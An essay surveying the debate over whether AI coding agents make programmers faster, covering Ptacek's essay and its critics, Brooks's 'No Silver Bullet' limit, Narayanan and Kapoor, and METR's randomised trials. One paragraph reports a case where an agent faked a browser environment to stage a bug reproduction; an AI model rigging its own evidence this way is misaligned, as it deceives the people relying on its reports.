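Thomas Ptacek, a programmer and security specialist at the cloud company Fly.io, wrote in "My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts" (June 2025) that some of the smartest people he knew "share a bone-deep belief that AI is a fad". He thought they were wrong about programming, but said he was inclined to believe the sceptics about art, music and writing. Willison (2025) counted 695 comments on the essay within two hours on the programmers' forum Hacker News.

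Ptacek began by arguing that anyone who had failed to get useful code out of a language model six months earlier was not doing what serious users now did. This was even more true of someone who had pasted snippets out of ChatGPT or tried Copilot two years before. The site frontpage reproduces a Hacker News exchange that shows both the strength and the weakness of this argument. One commenter had tried Copilot a few months earlier and found it "kind of neat-o". Another, who had spent $600 on Claude the previous month and found it well worth the money, replied that Copilot was a bad yardstick. The first commenter then asked how anybody was supposed to try the state of the art, which seemed to change every week, without spending half a mortgage payment.

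The fullest reply to Ptacek is *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI* by Ludicity, a blogger who runs a software consultancy. Ludicity accepted that the tools might have improved so fast that scepticism was correct in December and mistaken by June. "But then why did people sound exactly the same six months ago?" he asked. If the earlier tools were poor, the people who had raved about them were wrong, and many of those people were now raving about the new ones. This is a reason to give their testimony less weight, but it isn't evidence about the tools themselves.

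Ptacek had also quoted a friend who claimed to be "sipping rocket fuel" and said that teammates without AI seemed to be standing still. Ludicity's author had spoken to more than 150 professionals in the past year, many of them programmers. Some made him feel that he was standing still, but never because of their AI tools. His sample is larger than Ptacek's, but he chose the conversations himself, and he makes his living selling conventional engineering. After watching videos of people programming with agents, he concluded that the tools would help with a fair number of tedious problems but wouldn't make the work anything like orders of magnitude faster. Nat Bennett, a programmer he respects, told him that a couple of sentences to an agent had fixed the worst performance problem in an application. In the same change, the agent had made "an insane decision about exceptions", the code that deals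 with errors.

Ptacek next argued that agents check their own work. People who had used a chatbot for programming often complained that it invented functions that did not exist. A Hacker News commenter explained in May 2025 that when an agent does this, the program fails to compile, meaning that the computer can't translate it into a form it can run. The agent then reads the error message and tries again, and the user may never notice that anything went wrong.

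This does distinguish agents from earlier tools, but it works best on mistakes that produce an error message. Willison has called invented functions the least dangerous kind of error because they do produce one. Krycho used the title of *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly* to make the point that other errors are therefore the ones to worry about. A program that compiles and then charges a customer twice produces no error message unless somebody has written a test for it. Tests can also become a problem. Stefan Prandl, another programmer quoted by Ludicity, reported that an agent had spent five hours failing to fix errors in a set of tests.

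Luu describes a worse case, in which he asked an agent to prove it had reproduced a bug. It made a convincing video of the feature working before a change and failing after it. When he repeated the steps by hand, he found the agent had built a fake browser environment to stage the failure. A check is only worth much if the agent can't rig it. Agents can easily rig a demonstration they produce themselves, but they can rarely do the same with a compiler's checks.

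Ptacek's argument about code review caused the most annoyance. When people said they couldn't trust a language model's code, he replied that programmers have always been responsible for what they merge (accept into the shared version of a program). He said that reading other people's code is part of the job, and that anyone who can't digest a model's dull, repetitive code has a "skills issue". He added that human colleagues on a deadline also produce chaotic code. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, made a similar argument that month. He called code review "a fact of life and part of the job", and said he does it because he wants the code merged, whoever wrote it.

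Glyph, in *What Is Code Review For?*, doubts that people can do the job Ptacek assigns them. Reviewers miss bugs they aren't looking for, overlook even the ones they are looking for if the same bug keeps turning up, and tire when they have to stay alert all the time. Being responsible for a change doesn't make anyone better at spotting its faults. Willison, who agrees with Ptacek on most things, shares Hotz's worry that tidy-looking code lulls the reader, but he concludes that programmers should run the program and never trust code they haven't seen working.

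Since then, some advocates may have stopped reading the code altogether. *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* recalls that Willison once firmly distinguished careful work with agents, in which people read the code, from "vibe coding", in which they don't. The essay argues that advocates now accept programs that no human can understand, because a language model can explain whichever part needs changing. Ptacek's appeal to the ordinary duties of a reviewer no longer defends people who work this way.

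Ptacek answered two objections about harm. When programmers worried that models copy licensed code, he replied that no profession had shown more contempt for intellectual property than theirs. Ludicity's author answered that individual piracy hardly excuses large companies. The second objection, that models will eliminate jobs, assumes that the tools work, and Ptacek conceded much of it. He wrote that programmers automate other people's work for a living and that productivity gains mean "Fewer people doing the same stuff".

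The two men agree on more than their tone suggests. Both think language models help with some programming and that executives who order their staff to use AI are making a mistake. They disagree most over the hype. Ptacek thought AI was getting about as much attention as smartphones did in 2008, and that this was about right. Ludicity's author hears from directors who can't get money for a project unless they pretend it uses AI, and his own washing machine displays "optimizing with AI" with no explanation of what is being optimised.

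### Sanfilippo on usefulness without profits

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, created Redis, a database that many large websites rely on. In January 2026 he published "Don't fall into the anti-AI hype", which starts from values that many critics share. He loves writing software line by line, does not want AI to succeed economically, and would be happy to see the economic system upended if that led to a massive redistribution of wealth. He argues that none of this should affect his judgement of what the tools can do, because "facts are facts, and AI is going to change programming forever". In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he adds that it makes no difference if AI companies never recover their money and the stock market crashes.

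His evidence is his own work. A summary, *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype* (2026), lists some examples. With a model's help, he taught linenoise, his small program for editing text on a command line, to handle characters from every alphabet, and he tracked down timing-dependent failures in Redis's tests. He says jobs that once took weeks can now take hours, provided the programmer can state clearly what the result should be, keeps running the tests and corrects the agent when it gets off track.

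The conditions suited him unusually well because he wrote both programs and can probably tell at a glance when a change is wrong, which a newcomer could not do. He also did each job only once, so "weeks" is his estimate of how long it would have taken by hand. Still, these are specific changes to programs whose code anybody can inspect, which makes them better evidence than an anecdote about an anonymous friend.

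Given Zitron's figures, it is still unclear whether programmers would pay what the tools cost to provide. Sanfilippo's recent work suggests a partial answer. In a later post, he mentions that he is developing open-source software for running language models on one's own machine. A model that a programmer has already downloaded keeps working after its maker goes out of business, although nobody may then be paying to train a better one.

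In his closing advice, reproduced in hpc.social's *quoting antirez on ai*, he tells programmers to test the tools over weeks of work, because in a five-minute test "you can just reinforce your own beliefs". If the tools don't help, he says, they should try again every few months. The advice is reasonable because the tools change so quickly, but it means that a good result counts in favour of AI while a bad one is only a reason to try again later. Anyone who follows it would do well to decide beforehand what result would persuade them to stop.

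Some readers objected that Sanfilippo had assumed all programmers enjoy the same part of the work. He had written that what drove programmers was always building things, and that the fun was still there. A commenter on Hacker News replied that people program for different reasons, and that language models remove the part some of them liked. Mike McQuaid, who leads the open-source project Homebrew, welcomed the essay but went further than it did. McQuaid (2026) wrote that both people who call the tools useless and people who refuse to use them because they are unethical have "not understood how things have already changed". But people who refuse on ethical grounds may know perfectly well that the tools work.

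### Karpathy's change of mind

Andrej Karpathy's reversal matters because he had tried agents seriously and said publicly that they did not help him. In October 2025 he released nanochat, a compact program for training a small chatbot from scratch. He wrote nearly all of it by hand with autocomplete. He had tried the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI a few times and found them unhelpful on balance, perhaps because his code was too unlike their training data. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, he called what agents produced "slop" and said it would take about a decade to fix their shortcomings.

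By late February 2026 he was saying that it was hard to convey how much programming had changed in two months. In a statement that Willison reprinted, he said coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He credited better models that stayed coherent through long tasks and kept going when they hit trouble. He also said there were "a number of asterisks". Agents still needed direction and judgement from a person, and they worked best when the task was well specified and the result was easy to test. In January he had written that their mistakes were now less often syntax errors and more often subtle conceptual errors, like those a hasty junior programmer might make, and that they tended to overcomplicate things.

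Karpathy's October verdict is hard to attribute to incompetence or a lazy test, so it counts against Ptacek, who had called his friends nuts in June. If agents basically did not work until December, the friends had a point. The slowdown that METR measured with tools from early 2025 also supports their view.

Ptacek and Karpathy may have been doing different work. Ptacek had in mind the boring, repetitive code that fills most business software, which was common in the models' training data, while Karpathy's nanochat was unusual. A Hacker News commenter answering one of Sanfilippo's posts made the same distinction, complaining that language models still "fall over backwards" on rare tasks. If that is right, agents became useful for routine web code well before they became useful for Karpathy, and they may not be useful yet for some programmers.

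### Were the sceptics right at the time?

Many sceptics who now use agents say that they were right about the earlier tools, and that the technology changed while their judgement stayed the same. There is good evidence for this. Agents were feeble in 2023, and Karpathy was still unimpressed by those of autumn 2025. Even Sanfilippo gives a similar account, writing at the end of 2025 that language models had improved "to the point most skeptics started to use LLMs anyway", because the return was now acceptable to many more people. He was describing people who had weighed a tool's drawbacks against its benefits and changed their conclusion when the benefits grew.

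This defence covers only what sceptics said about the tools available at the time. A sceptic who wrote in 2024 that agents couldn't be trusted with a large program need not retract that. But the claim that they never could be, because a program trained to predict text can only imitate, was a forecast, and the improvement since then counts against it. The same standard applies to enthusiasts. Those who announced in 2023 that agents could already do a programmer's job were wrong, even if they correctly predicted that agents would improve, and a company that dismissed its programmers on their advice would have made a mistake.

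### Advocates who turn hostile

The other reply concerns how people conduct the dispute, which also affects the evidence. In January 2026 the programmer Lewis Campbell published *The insecure evangelism of LLM maximalists*. According to the summary *A Skeptical Perspective on LLM Maximalism in Programming*, Campbell finds language models useful as "digital clerks" that search documentation and help with limited pieces of code. He considers programming mainly by prompt a crutch that stops people from acquiring real skill. He suspects that advocates who attack anyone with a different experience are insecure about their own ability.

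Readers quickly pointed out that Willison and Sanfilippo, two of the most visible advocates, are excellent programmers with little to be insecure about, although one of these readers wasn't sure that Campbell meant them. A Hacker News commenter offered a testable version of the idea. He said that language models wrote better code than he did in languages he barely knew, but rarely in those he knew well, and that anyone who always found the model's code better was "probably just below average at programming". On this account, the benefit depends on how well the programmer knows the area, so two honest people could report opposite experiences of the same tool. This can't be the whole explanation, because Sanfilippo reports large gains on programs he wrote himself.

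Ptacek's essay gives Campbell some support. Besides the "skills issue" remark, Ptacek wrote that talented people were, "out of spite", doing work that language models already did better. He later said that he mainly wanted to break up a stale and uninformed argument. Campbell's diagnosis of insecurity has the same fault as Ptacek's of spite, because each explains a disagreement about tools by a defect in the people on the other side. Sceptics have been no gentler. Zitron called the rhetoric of Newton's essay "disgraceful", and Ludicity is much ruder. The technology writer Anil Dash, whom Willison (2025) quoted that September, agreed with nearly every common criticism of AI but thought that competing to phrase it scathingly had "done zero to slow down adoption".

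This abuse probably distorts what people report. Programmers may keep quiet about a failed experiment because they expect to hear "skills issue", or about using AI every day because their friends despise it. Ronacher suspects that for every company that advertises its use of AI, there are many more where staff use it in secret.

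## Positions between the two camps

Some programmers think language models are useful but that the gains from them must be modest or slow to arrive. Others accept that the models may be useful but object to them for other reasons, and would refuse to use them however well they worked. People tend to overlook both positions when they argue over whether the tools are useful or useless.

### Brooks's limit on productivity

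The argument for modest gains is older than language models. In 1986 Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and their operating system, published the essay "No Silver Bullet". He predicted that no single new technology or management method would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. In April 2026 a web developer applied Brooks's reasoning to language models in *Let's talk about LLMs*.

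Brooks divided the difficulties of making software into accidental and essential ones. He took the word "accidental" from Aristotle, who used it for a property that a thing could lose and still be the same thing. Accidental difficulties come from the tools. For example, some programming languages make the programmer reserve and release the computer's memory by hand, but others do it automatically, so the chore isn't part of the problem the program is meant to solve. Essential difficulties belong to the problem itself, such as deciding what the program should do in every case and how its parts fit together. In a 1995 passage quoted in *No AI Silver Bullet*, Brooks described the essence as "the mental crafting of the conceptual construct" and the accident as its implementation.

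The limit follows from arithmetic. Suppose a job takes one unit of time and a share *f* of it is accidental. If a tool eliminates that share, 1 − *f* remains, so the job goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. The speedup is twofold if *f* is 0.5 and reaches tenfold only if *f* is 0.9. A tool that speeds up the accidental part by a factor *s* gives a smaller overall speedup of 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*). With *f* at 0.5, a tool that does the accidental work ten times as fast makes the whole job about 1.8 times as fast.

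The result therefore depends on *f*. *Let's talk about LLMs* argues that eliminating all the remaining accidental difficulty probably wouldn't even double productivity in many mature kinds of programming. Other estimates start from the share of time programmers spend writing code. Brooks's rule of thumb for scheduling gave coding one-sixth of the total. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, cite a 2019 review in which the figure ranged from 9% to 61% across studies. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan estimated that coding and debugging together take perhaps a third of the time.

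| Share of the work that disappears | Source of the estimate | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | Lowest figure in the 2019 review | 1.1 times |
| 17% | Brooks's scheduling rule | 1.2 times |
| 33% | Narayanan's keynote | 1.5 times |
| 61% | Highest figure in the 2019 review | 2.6 times |
| 90% | Brooks's threshold for a tenfold gain | 10 times |

Time spent coding is only a rough measure of accidental work. Programmers do some of their hardest thinking while they type, and they lose hours to accidental chores that aren't coding, such as getting a test machine to start.

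*Let's talk about LLMs* also quotes an example from the chief executive of the networking company Tailscale. Claude writes a code change in three minutes instead of 30, but a colleague still takes five hours to review it, so the change is ready about 8% sooner. If the programmer spends the saved 27 minutes checking the code, the change isn't ready any sooner.

The essay is less convincing when it argues that programmers lose little by waiting. Its author reasons that if language models never become a silver bullet, people who ignored them will have missed little, and if they do become one, the breakthrough will make today's skills with them obsolete. This argument omits the outcome that the essay's own reasoning makes most likely, a gain of perhaps 1.5 or two times. Such a gain is far short of tenfold but still large, since even at 1.5 times a programmer finishes three days' work in two.

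### Does AI touch only accidental work?

The argument's weak point is its premise that language models help only with implementation. Brooks himself thought that clients could not say exactly what they wanted until they had tried some versions of the product, and he recommended rapid prototypes to attack the essential difficulty. Even Hotz rates agents highly for prototypes. If a client can try five versions in a week instead of one, the tool has helped the client decide what to build.

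Agents also make design decisions, although not always good ones. In January, Karpathy complained that their mistakes had become conceptual, which could happen only if programmers were already leaving some of the concepts to them. This autumn's mathematical proofs are clearly conceptual work. But a proof starts from an exact statement of what to prove, and programmers seldom have an equally exact statement of what to build. *LLMs / 2026-06-05* (2026) quotes Brooks's remark that even a perfect verification shows only that a program meets its specification. Brooks thought arriving at a complete specification was the hardest part of building software.

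This may explain how Sanfilippo could do weeks of work in hours. Finishing two working weeks' work in four hours is a 20-fold speedup, so by Brooks's formula at least 95% of the work was accidental. He had done most of the essential work years before, when he wrote the programs himself.

A project at the internet company Cloudflare went less well. Its programmers used language models to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites, with agents to review the code and more agents to answer the reviews. According to *Let's talk about LLMs*, the released version had security holes and at first could not run even the default Next.js application. The team had chosen which features to rebuild and copied only the matching tests, which left out an old test that checked whether the framework failed safely when a file was incomplete. The specification had come to include years of experience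 with such odd cases, but nobody had told the agents about them. A more careful team might have copied every test if it had known that the tests mattered.

The history of programming also gives some reason to doubt the low estimates of *f*. Narayanan said in his keynote that since the days of machine code, many successive waves of tools had each raised productivity nearly tenfold. If so, close to 90% of the work must have been accidental each time, and programmers at the time probably did not see it that way. Today's programmers could be making the same mistake. Brooks argued that the first step away from machine code brought the biggest gain, and that later steps had less accidental work left to remove. Narayanan and Kapoor endorse his conclusion, although it is hard to reconcile with a history of repeated tenfold gains.

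Brooks's formula is sound, but nobody knows *f* well enough to calculate the limit, and *f* probably varies a great deal between jobs. The formula does explain why a programmer can report a twentyfold gain on one task while the company's releases hardly speed up.

### AI as normal technology

Brooks argues that the size of the gain is limited, while Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on how soon it can arrive. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They reject both utopian and dystopian views that treat it as something like a new species. They predict that economic and social transformation will take decades, and they recommend that people keep AI under control as a tool.

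In his keynote, Narayanan divided the process into four stages and illustrated them with programming. Laboratories improve the models, and companies turn them into products such as coding agents. Individuals then learn to use the products well. Finally, organisations, jobs and laws change to suit them. He expects this last stage to take decades and thinks it has not really started, even in software. Factories went through something similar with electricity. Owners first replaced the steam engine with electric power and changed nothing else, which did not work. It took 40 years to learn that electricity could go wherever a machine needed it, and to rearrange factories around the assembly line.

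Many people who are offered a tool may not use it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in September 2025, reports that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Use rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to such a model automatically. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between models and products, because a better product had removed the need to choose a model.

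In June 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor described programming as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Programmers decide what to build, write the code, and then test it, maintain it and take responsibility for it. AI has shortened the writing, but the other two stages take about as long as before. They cite Demirer and colleagues' finding that agents increased the amount of code written far more than the number of releases. They conclude that better models alone will not bring mass layoffs of software engineers, because people would still have to decide what to build and deliver it even if AI wrote perfect code instantly.

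In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) objects that nobody has explained why AI can't take over the outer layers too, since companies could pay people to be recorded doing any remaining task and train the next model on the recordings. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that when an agent can make a decision well, every competitor can get the same decision, so people compete on harder ones. They add that society can use professional norms, law and policy to require a person to answer for what a company delivers.

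The reply about competition works only if people will always be better at the harder decisions, which theahura doubts. The reply about accountability is stronger, but it rests on a choice that people may not make rather than on a limit of the technology. Some advocates already accept programs that nobody has read. Narayanan and Kapoor think such carelessness is rare where the stakes are high, and that stories of agents deleting a company's data spread because they are shocking. They also admit that nobody has good data on how common such carelessness is.

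The same gap makes the thesis hard to test. According to their guide, neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis, since it concerns what happens after a model exists. This is consistent, but it rules out the autumn's proofs as evidence against the thesis and failed products as evidence for it. Programmers took up coding agents within about a year, but Narayanan can class this as part of the individual learning stage. Better evidence against him would be companies that let agents decide on, build and release important software with hardly any human checking, and came to no harm.

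Some sceptics cite the essay in support of their view, but Narayanan and Kapoor say they are not sceptics. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study the obstacles to AI's effects. They called advanced AI transformative but expected the pace of change to depend more on people and organisations than on the models.

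### Refusal whatever the usefulness

Other critics raise objections that don't depend on how fast or how large the gains will be. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the writer Watters (2026) answered Narayanan and Kapoor in a November talk on AI in education, arguing that people can refuse the technology. In *The Future of Everything is Lies, I Guess*, the programmer who blogs as aphyr recalls attending a talk on new cloud hardware for training language models around 2019, about three years before ChatGPT. He asked whether it was ethical to make the technology cheaper when it might bring new kinds of spam and propaganda. If he was right to worry, better models make the problem worse.

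Many programmers object that AI companies trained on their code without asking. Open-source licences let anyone reuse code on certain conditions, which often include keeping the author's name on it, but a model's output normally names nobody. In November 2022 a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over this. Even if a court finds the training lawful, programmers may still feel that the companies took something they had not offered. Evidence that Copilot saves time doesn't resolve the copyright dispute or the objection about consent. It could even help a plaintiff, since American courts consider the effect on the market for the original when deciding whether copying is fair use.

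Some people who praise the tools also complain of losing their craft. *Notes from the AI Coding Transition*, by a software engineer whose work changed sharply in 2026, lists awe, grief and "frenetic productivity" along with fading skills and a weaker understanding of what he ships. Measuring his output would confirm the productivity but not the grief. The fading skills are partly a practical problem, though, because someone who no longer understands the code will be worse at checking it.

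A more useful model weakens the objection that its electricity is a poor use of resources, because that objection depends on comparing the electricity with what the model provides. People who object to a data centre's effects on its neighbours have less reason to care how many programmers it helps. Both kinds of objection are compatible with the normal-technology thesis. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against present harms, among which the reviewer includes environmental damage and lost jobs.

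The objection about jobs grows stronger as the tools improve, but it includes a forecast that can be tested. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Federal Reserve paper which found that American employment of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The estimate leaves out the self-employed. Since March 2025 New York has asked companies that announce mass layoffs to say whether automation was a cause. By late May 2026 only one, Nespresso, had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may under-report, but the figures give little support to the idea that AI has already caused mass layoffs. The figures are less reassuring for people looking for a first job, because AI seems to reduce hiring more than it increases dismissals.

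When employers make AI use compulsory, the dispute is also about who should decide. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, has argued that chief executives easily overrate AI because they build a quick prototype and never see the other 90% of the work. Evidence that a tool helps the average programmer doesn't show that it helps a particular one, or that a manager should override someone who has tried it and prefers to work without it. *Let's talk about LLMs* describes the claim that AI will happen "whether you like it or not" as disturbing, and points out that it assumes what advocates need to prove.

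People often express complaints of this kind as claims that the tools don't work. When the payments company Block laid off 4,000 people in February and credited AI, Naoko Takeda, a data scientist there, wrote that the company had "shoved AI down everyone's throats" and that she had seen very little gain in productivity. She turned down a 75% raise and left. She may well have been right on both points, but better software would have addressed only her complaint about productivity.

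The habit has several plausible causes, though nobody seems to have measured how much each contributes. A manager has to consider a programmer's complaint that the tool is slow, because it is a business argument, but can more easily dismiss an objection of conscience. Someone who thinks using a tool is wrong also has little reason to spend weeks learning it, and may get poor results and report them honestly. In a passage reproduced in Conffab's *The Interface Is No Longer the Product*, Ronacher distinguishes people who say that coding agents look flawed in principle from people who have used them. "Useless" can also mean that a tool does nothing the speaker values.

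The habit also puts critics' credibility at risk, a danger Willison warned of in 2023. Once the code runs, colleagues may conclude that the objection has been answered, although nobody has asked permission from the people whose code was used for training or given the programmer a choice.

### The facts in dispute

Evidence can help answer four questions on which these positions and those of the two camps differ, but it can't settle how much craft or consent should matter.

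- Do the tools make programmers faster, counting the time they spend on instructions, checks and repairs? Many enthusiasts report large gains, Hotz suspects that he would have been quicker by hand, and Brooks's argument allows a real gain but rules out a tenfold one unless nearly all the work is accidental.
- Does faster coding produce more finished software, and does anyone benefit from it? Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the benefit to wait until organisations change. Enthusiasts such as Karpathy think a skilled person with agents can already get far more done.
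- How much work do the tools push onto people who did not choose them, such as the volunteers who review contributions to open-source projects? A programmer's gain may be somebody else's loss, and critics who refuse the tools often give this as a reason.
- Are the models reliable enough to work without a person checking each result, and can they find anything new? Marcus expects errors on unfamiliar problems to persist, while theahura expects models to go on acquiring abilities until they cover everything people can do.

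## Whether AI tools make programmers faster

Results from randomised trials since 2022 have ranged from AI saving programmers more than half their time to slowing them down by about a fifth, even though this seems like the easiest of these questions to answer. In these trials, researchers randomly choose who gets the tool, or which tasks people may use it on, and then time the work. Without random assignment, the keenest programmers or the easiest tasks might end up with the AI, and researchers couldn't separate their effect from the tool's.

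### The early trials

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, reported the figure that enthusiasts quoted most in the early years. They asked 95 developers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and those who had GitHub's Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, took 55.8% less time than those who didn't. Some of the researchers worked for GitHub, but the task is a bigger weakness. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that it is unlike most professional work and probably similar to much of the code that Copilot learned from. The developers could also see the automatic tests that their server had to pass. The result is good evidence that Copilot helped developers finish a small, standard, exactly specified job faster.

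*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by the economist Zheyuan Cui and colleagues, combined three experiments on developers doing their ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company gave an autocomplete tool to a random selection of its developers. Across 4,867 developers, those who used the tool completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the data are reasonably compatible with effects from about 6% to 46% (the 95% confidence interval). Less experienced developers were more likely to take up the tool and gained more from it.

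This trial is much larger and more realistic, but it counted completed work rather than timing it. Becker and colleagues point out that a programmer with AI may split one change into two, which raises the count without any more work getting done. Random assignment shows that the tool raised the count, but not how much of the increase was extra work.

Other results from these years were mostly favourable too. In a trial at Google, AI cut the time spent on a set task by an estimated 21%. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's own developers, summarises the rest of the literature as positive with exceptions. In one small study, 19 developers brought their own work, and AI resolved only about half of the tasks. Field experiments gave conflicting results on whether developers with AI got more pull requests accepted.

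### METR's trial of 2025

METR, which tests what AI systems can do, designed its trial to avoid these weaknesses. Becker, Rush and two colleagues recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on projects they already knew. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects had strict standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

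Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and broke up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI before a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. When it was, they could use any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they could not use generative AI. They recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked on each job, including any corrections after another programmer's review. METR paid them $150 an hour.

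The developers defined the jobs before the coin flip, so AI could affect the result only by changing how long a given job took, not by producing more commits or longer code.

The developers completed 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The jobs with AI allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI jobs happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure adjusts for this. Because the interval nearly reaches zero, the trial is stronger evidence that AI did not save these developers much time than that it slowed them by as much as a fifth.

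The developers had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outsiders' forecasts were even less accurate, as 34 economists predicted a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. The developers' forecasts for individual jobs correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6, both with and without AI. They could tell which jobs would take longer, but they expected AI to shorten the work when it lengthened it.

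METR looked into 20 possible explanations and found some support for five. One was that developers lost more time on kinds of job they already knew well, where they had little to learn from a model. By contrast, one developer who had never used Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a change, thought AI had saved him three hours. The size of the projects and the unwritten knowledge they depended on also made the tools less useful. For example, a maintainer may know that an odd-looking line has to stay because older programs depend on it, but the model doesn't have that information.

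The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and doing the job by hand. METR's staff labelled what developers were doing in recordings of their work. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent about 9% of it reviewing and cleaning up the model's output and 4% waiting for it, and they were idle somewhat more.

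METR's fifth explanation is the only one that accounts for why the developers kept using the tools when they were free to stop. They thought the tools were helping. METR warns that all five explanations are only suggestive, because dividing 246 jobs into smaller groups leaves too few in each for firm conclusions.

### Why slower work can feel faster

Domenic Denicola, one of the 16, maintains jsdom, a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. He did 19 jobs for the trial on weekends in March and April 2025, nine of them with AI allowed. He has said he was most surprised by how badly the agent fitted in with the existing code. When he asked it for large numbers of similar tests, it did not follow conventions it could have copied from examples in neighbouring folders. After he refined his instructions, it would write three or four good tests in a row and then go wrong, often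 bizarrely, and he had to start a new session.

He thinks he lost a lot of time to stumbles like these. On the jobs without AI, he just wrote code he understood well. Repetitive work was more fun with the agent, because getting it to do everything by itself became a sort of game, but he writes, "I don't think it was faster."

His two worst overruns were both on jobs with AI. He had expected one to take half an hour and the other an hour, and each took more than four hours. He doesn't make much of this, because nobody knows how long the same jobs would have taken him by hand, and some of his jobs without AI also overran. Only the average over many jobs can show the tool's effect, so a programmer's memory of a few striking successes or failures is a poor guide to it.

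A programmer may also prefer a tool that makes work easier, even if it takes longer. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study published in November, found that 51% of technical staff who used agents said the agents reduced their mental load, while 31% said the agents increased it. A programmer who is less tired at the end of the day could easily conclude that the work went faster. METR considered this explanation, but the developers in its trial disagreed about whether AI had made their work easier.

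### Objections to the trial

The most common objection is that the participants didn't know how to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before. Readers of the newsletter thezvi argued about this, and one found it absurd that a tool might take more than 50 hours to learn while slowing its users down and convincing them they were faster. METR's data give the objection little support. Developers who already knew Cursor lost about as much time as those who didn't, and the result hardly changed when METR left out each developer's first eight tasks with AI. The one participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with it, but there could be many reasons for one person's result.

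Denicola also doubts that inexperience explains much, since he found the agent easy to learn. But he concedes that he never wrote down his project's rules for it, because doing so would not have been worth the effort for nine jobs. A daily user would have had more reason to write them. The trial therefore shows how people performed with basic training, but not what they could have achieved after months of adapting their tools and habits.

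METR used the working time that developers reported for each job, although another reader of thezvi suggested that the study had measured time on the clock while the developers were thinking of their own effort. Even the measured slowdown therefore depends on developers recording their hours honestly, but screen recordings provided a check, and METR found a similar slowdown using other measures of time. Hourly pay gave the developers no reason to hurry, but this applied equally to the jobs without AI.

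The trial's main limitation is that its sixteen participants, all maintainers of old, large, carefully reviewed projects, are not typical programmers. Becker and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their findings are compatible with large savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Sceptics who cite the trial as proof that AI slows programmers down are making a claim that METR explicitly declined to make. The trial does refute the claim that AI speeds up everyone who writes software. It also shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time, which casts doubt on much of the testimony from enthusiasts.

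### The follow-up that broke down

The tools in the first trial soon became outdated, and METR started a second trial in August 2025. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its data were too unreliable to measure the current effect of AI. The 57 developers in the second trial, ten of them from the first, had submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. The new recruits' projects were more varied, and some were smaller and newer.

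| Developers | Tools from | Change in time per job with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign here means jobs took less time. Both later intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with a useful saving, no effect or a small loss.

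Several writers have misread these figures. *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity*, a web page that summarises eight studies, states that "the slowdown shrank to -4%", when the new recruits were in fact slightly faster. METR made this mistake easy by reporting a "speedup" of −18%, which would normally mean a slowdown. Denicola's essay uses the opposite sign convention, giving the first trial's interval as −40% to −2% to mean that the developers were slower. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complains about posts that overstate the speedup by presenting the follow-up as proof of an 18% boost, which ignores both the interval and METR's own warning.

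METR distrusts the data mainly because of selection effects, distortions that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. By late 2025, some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

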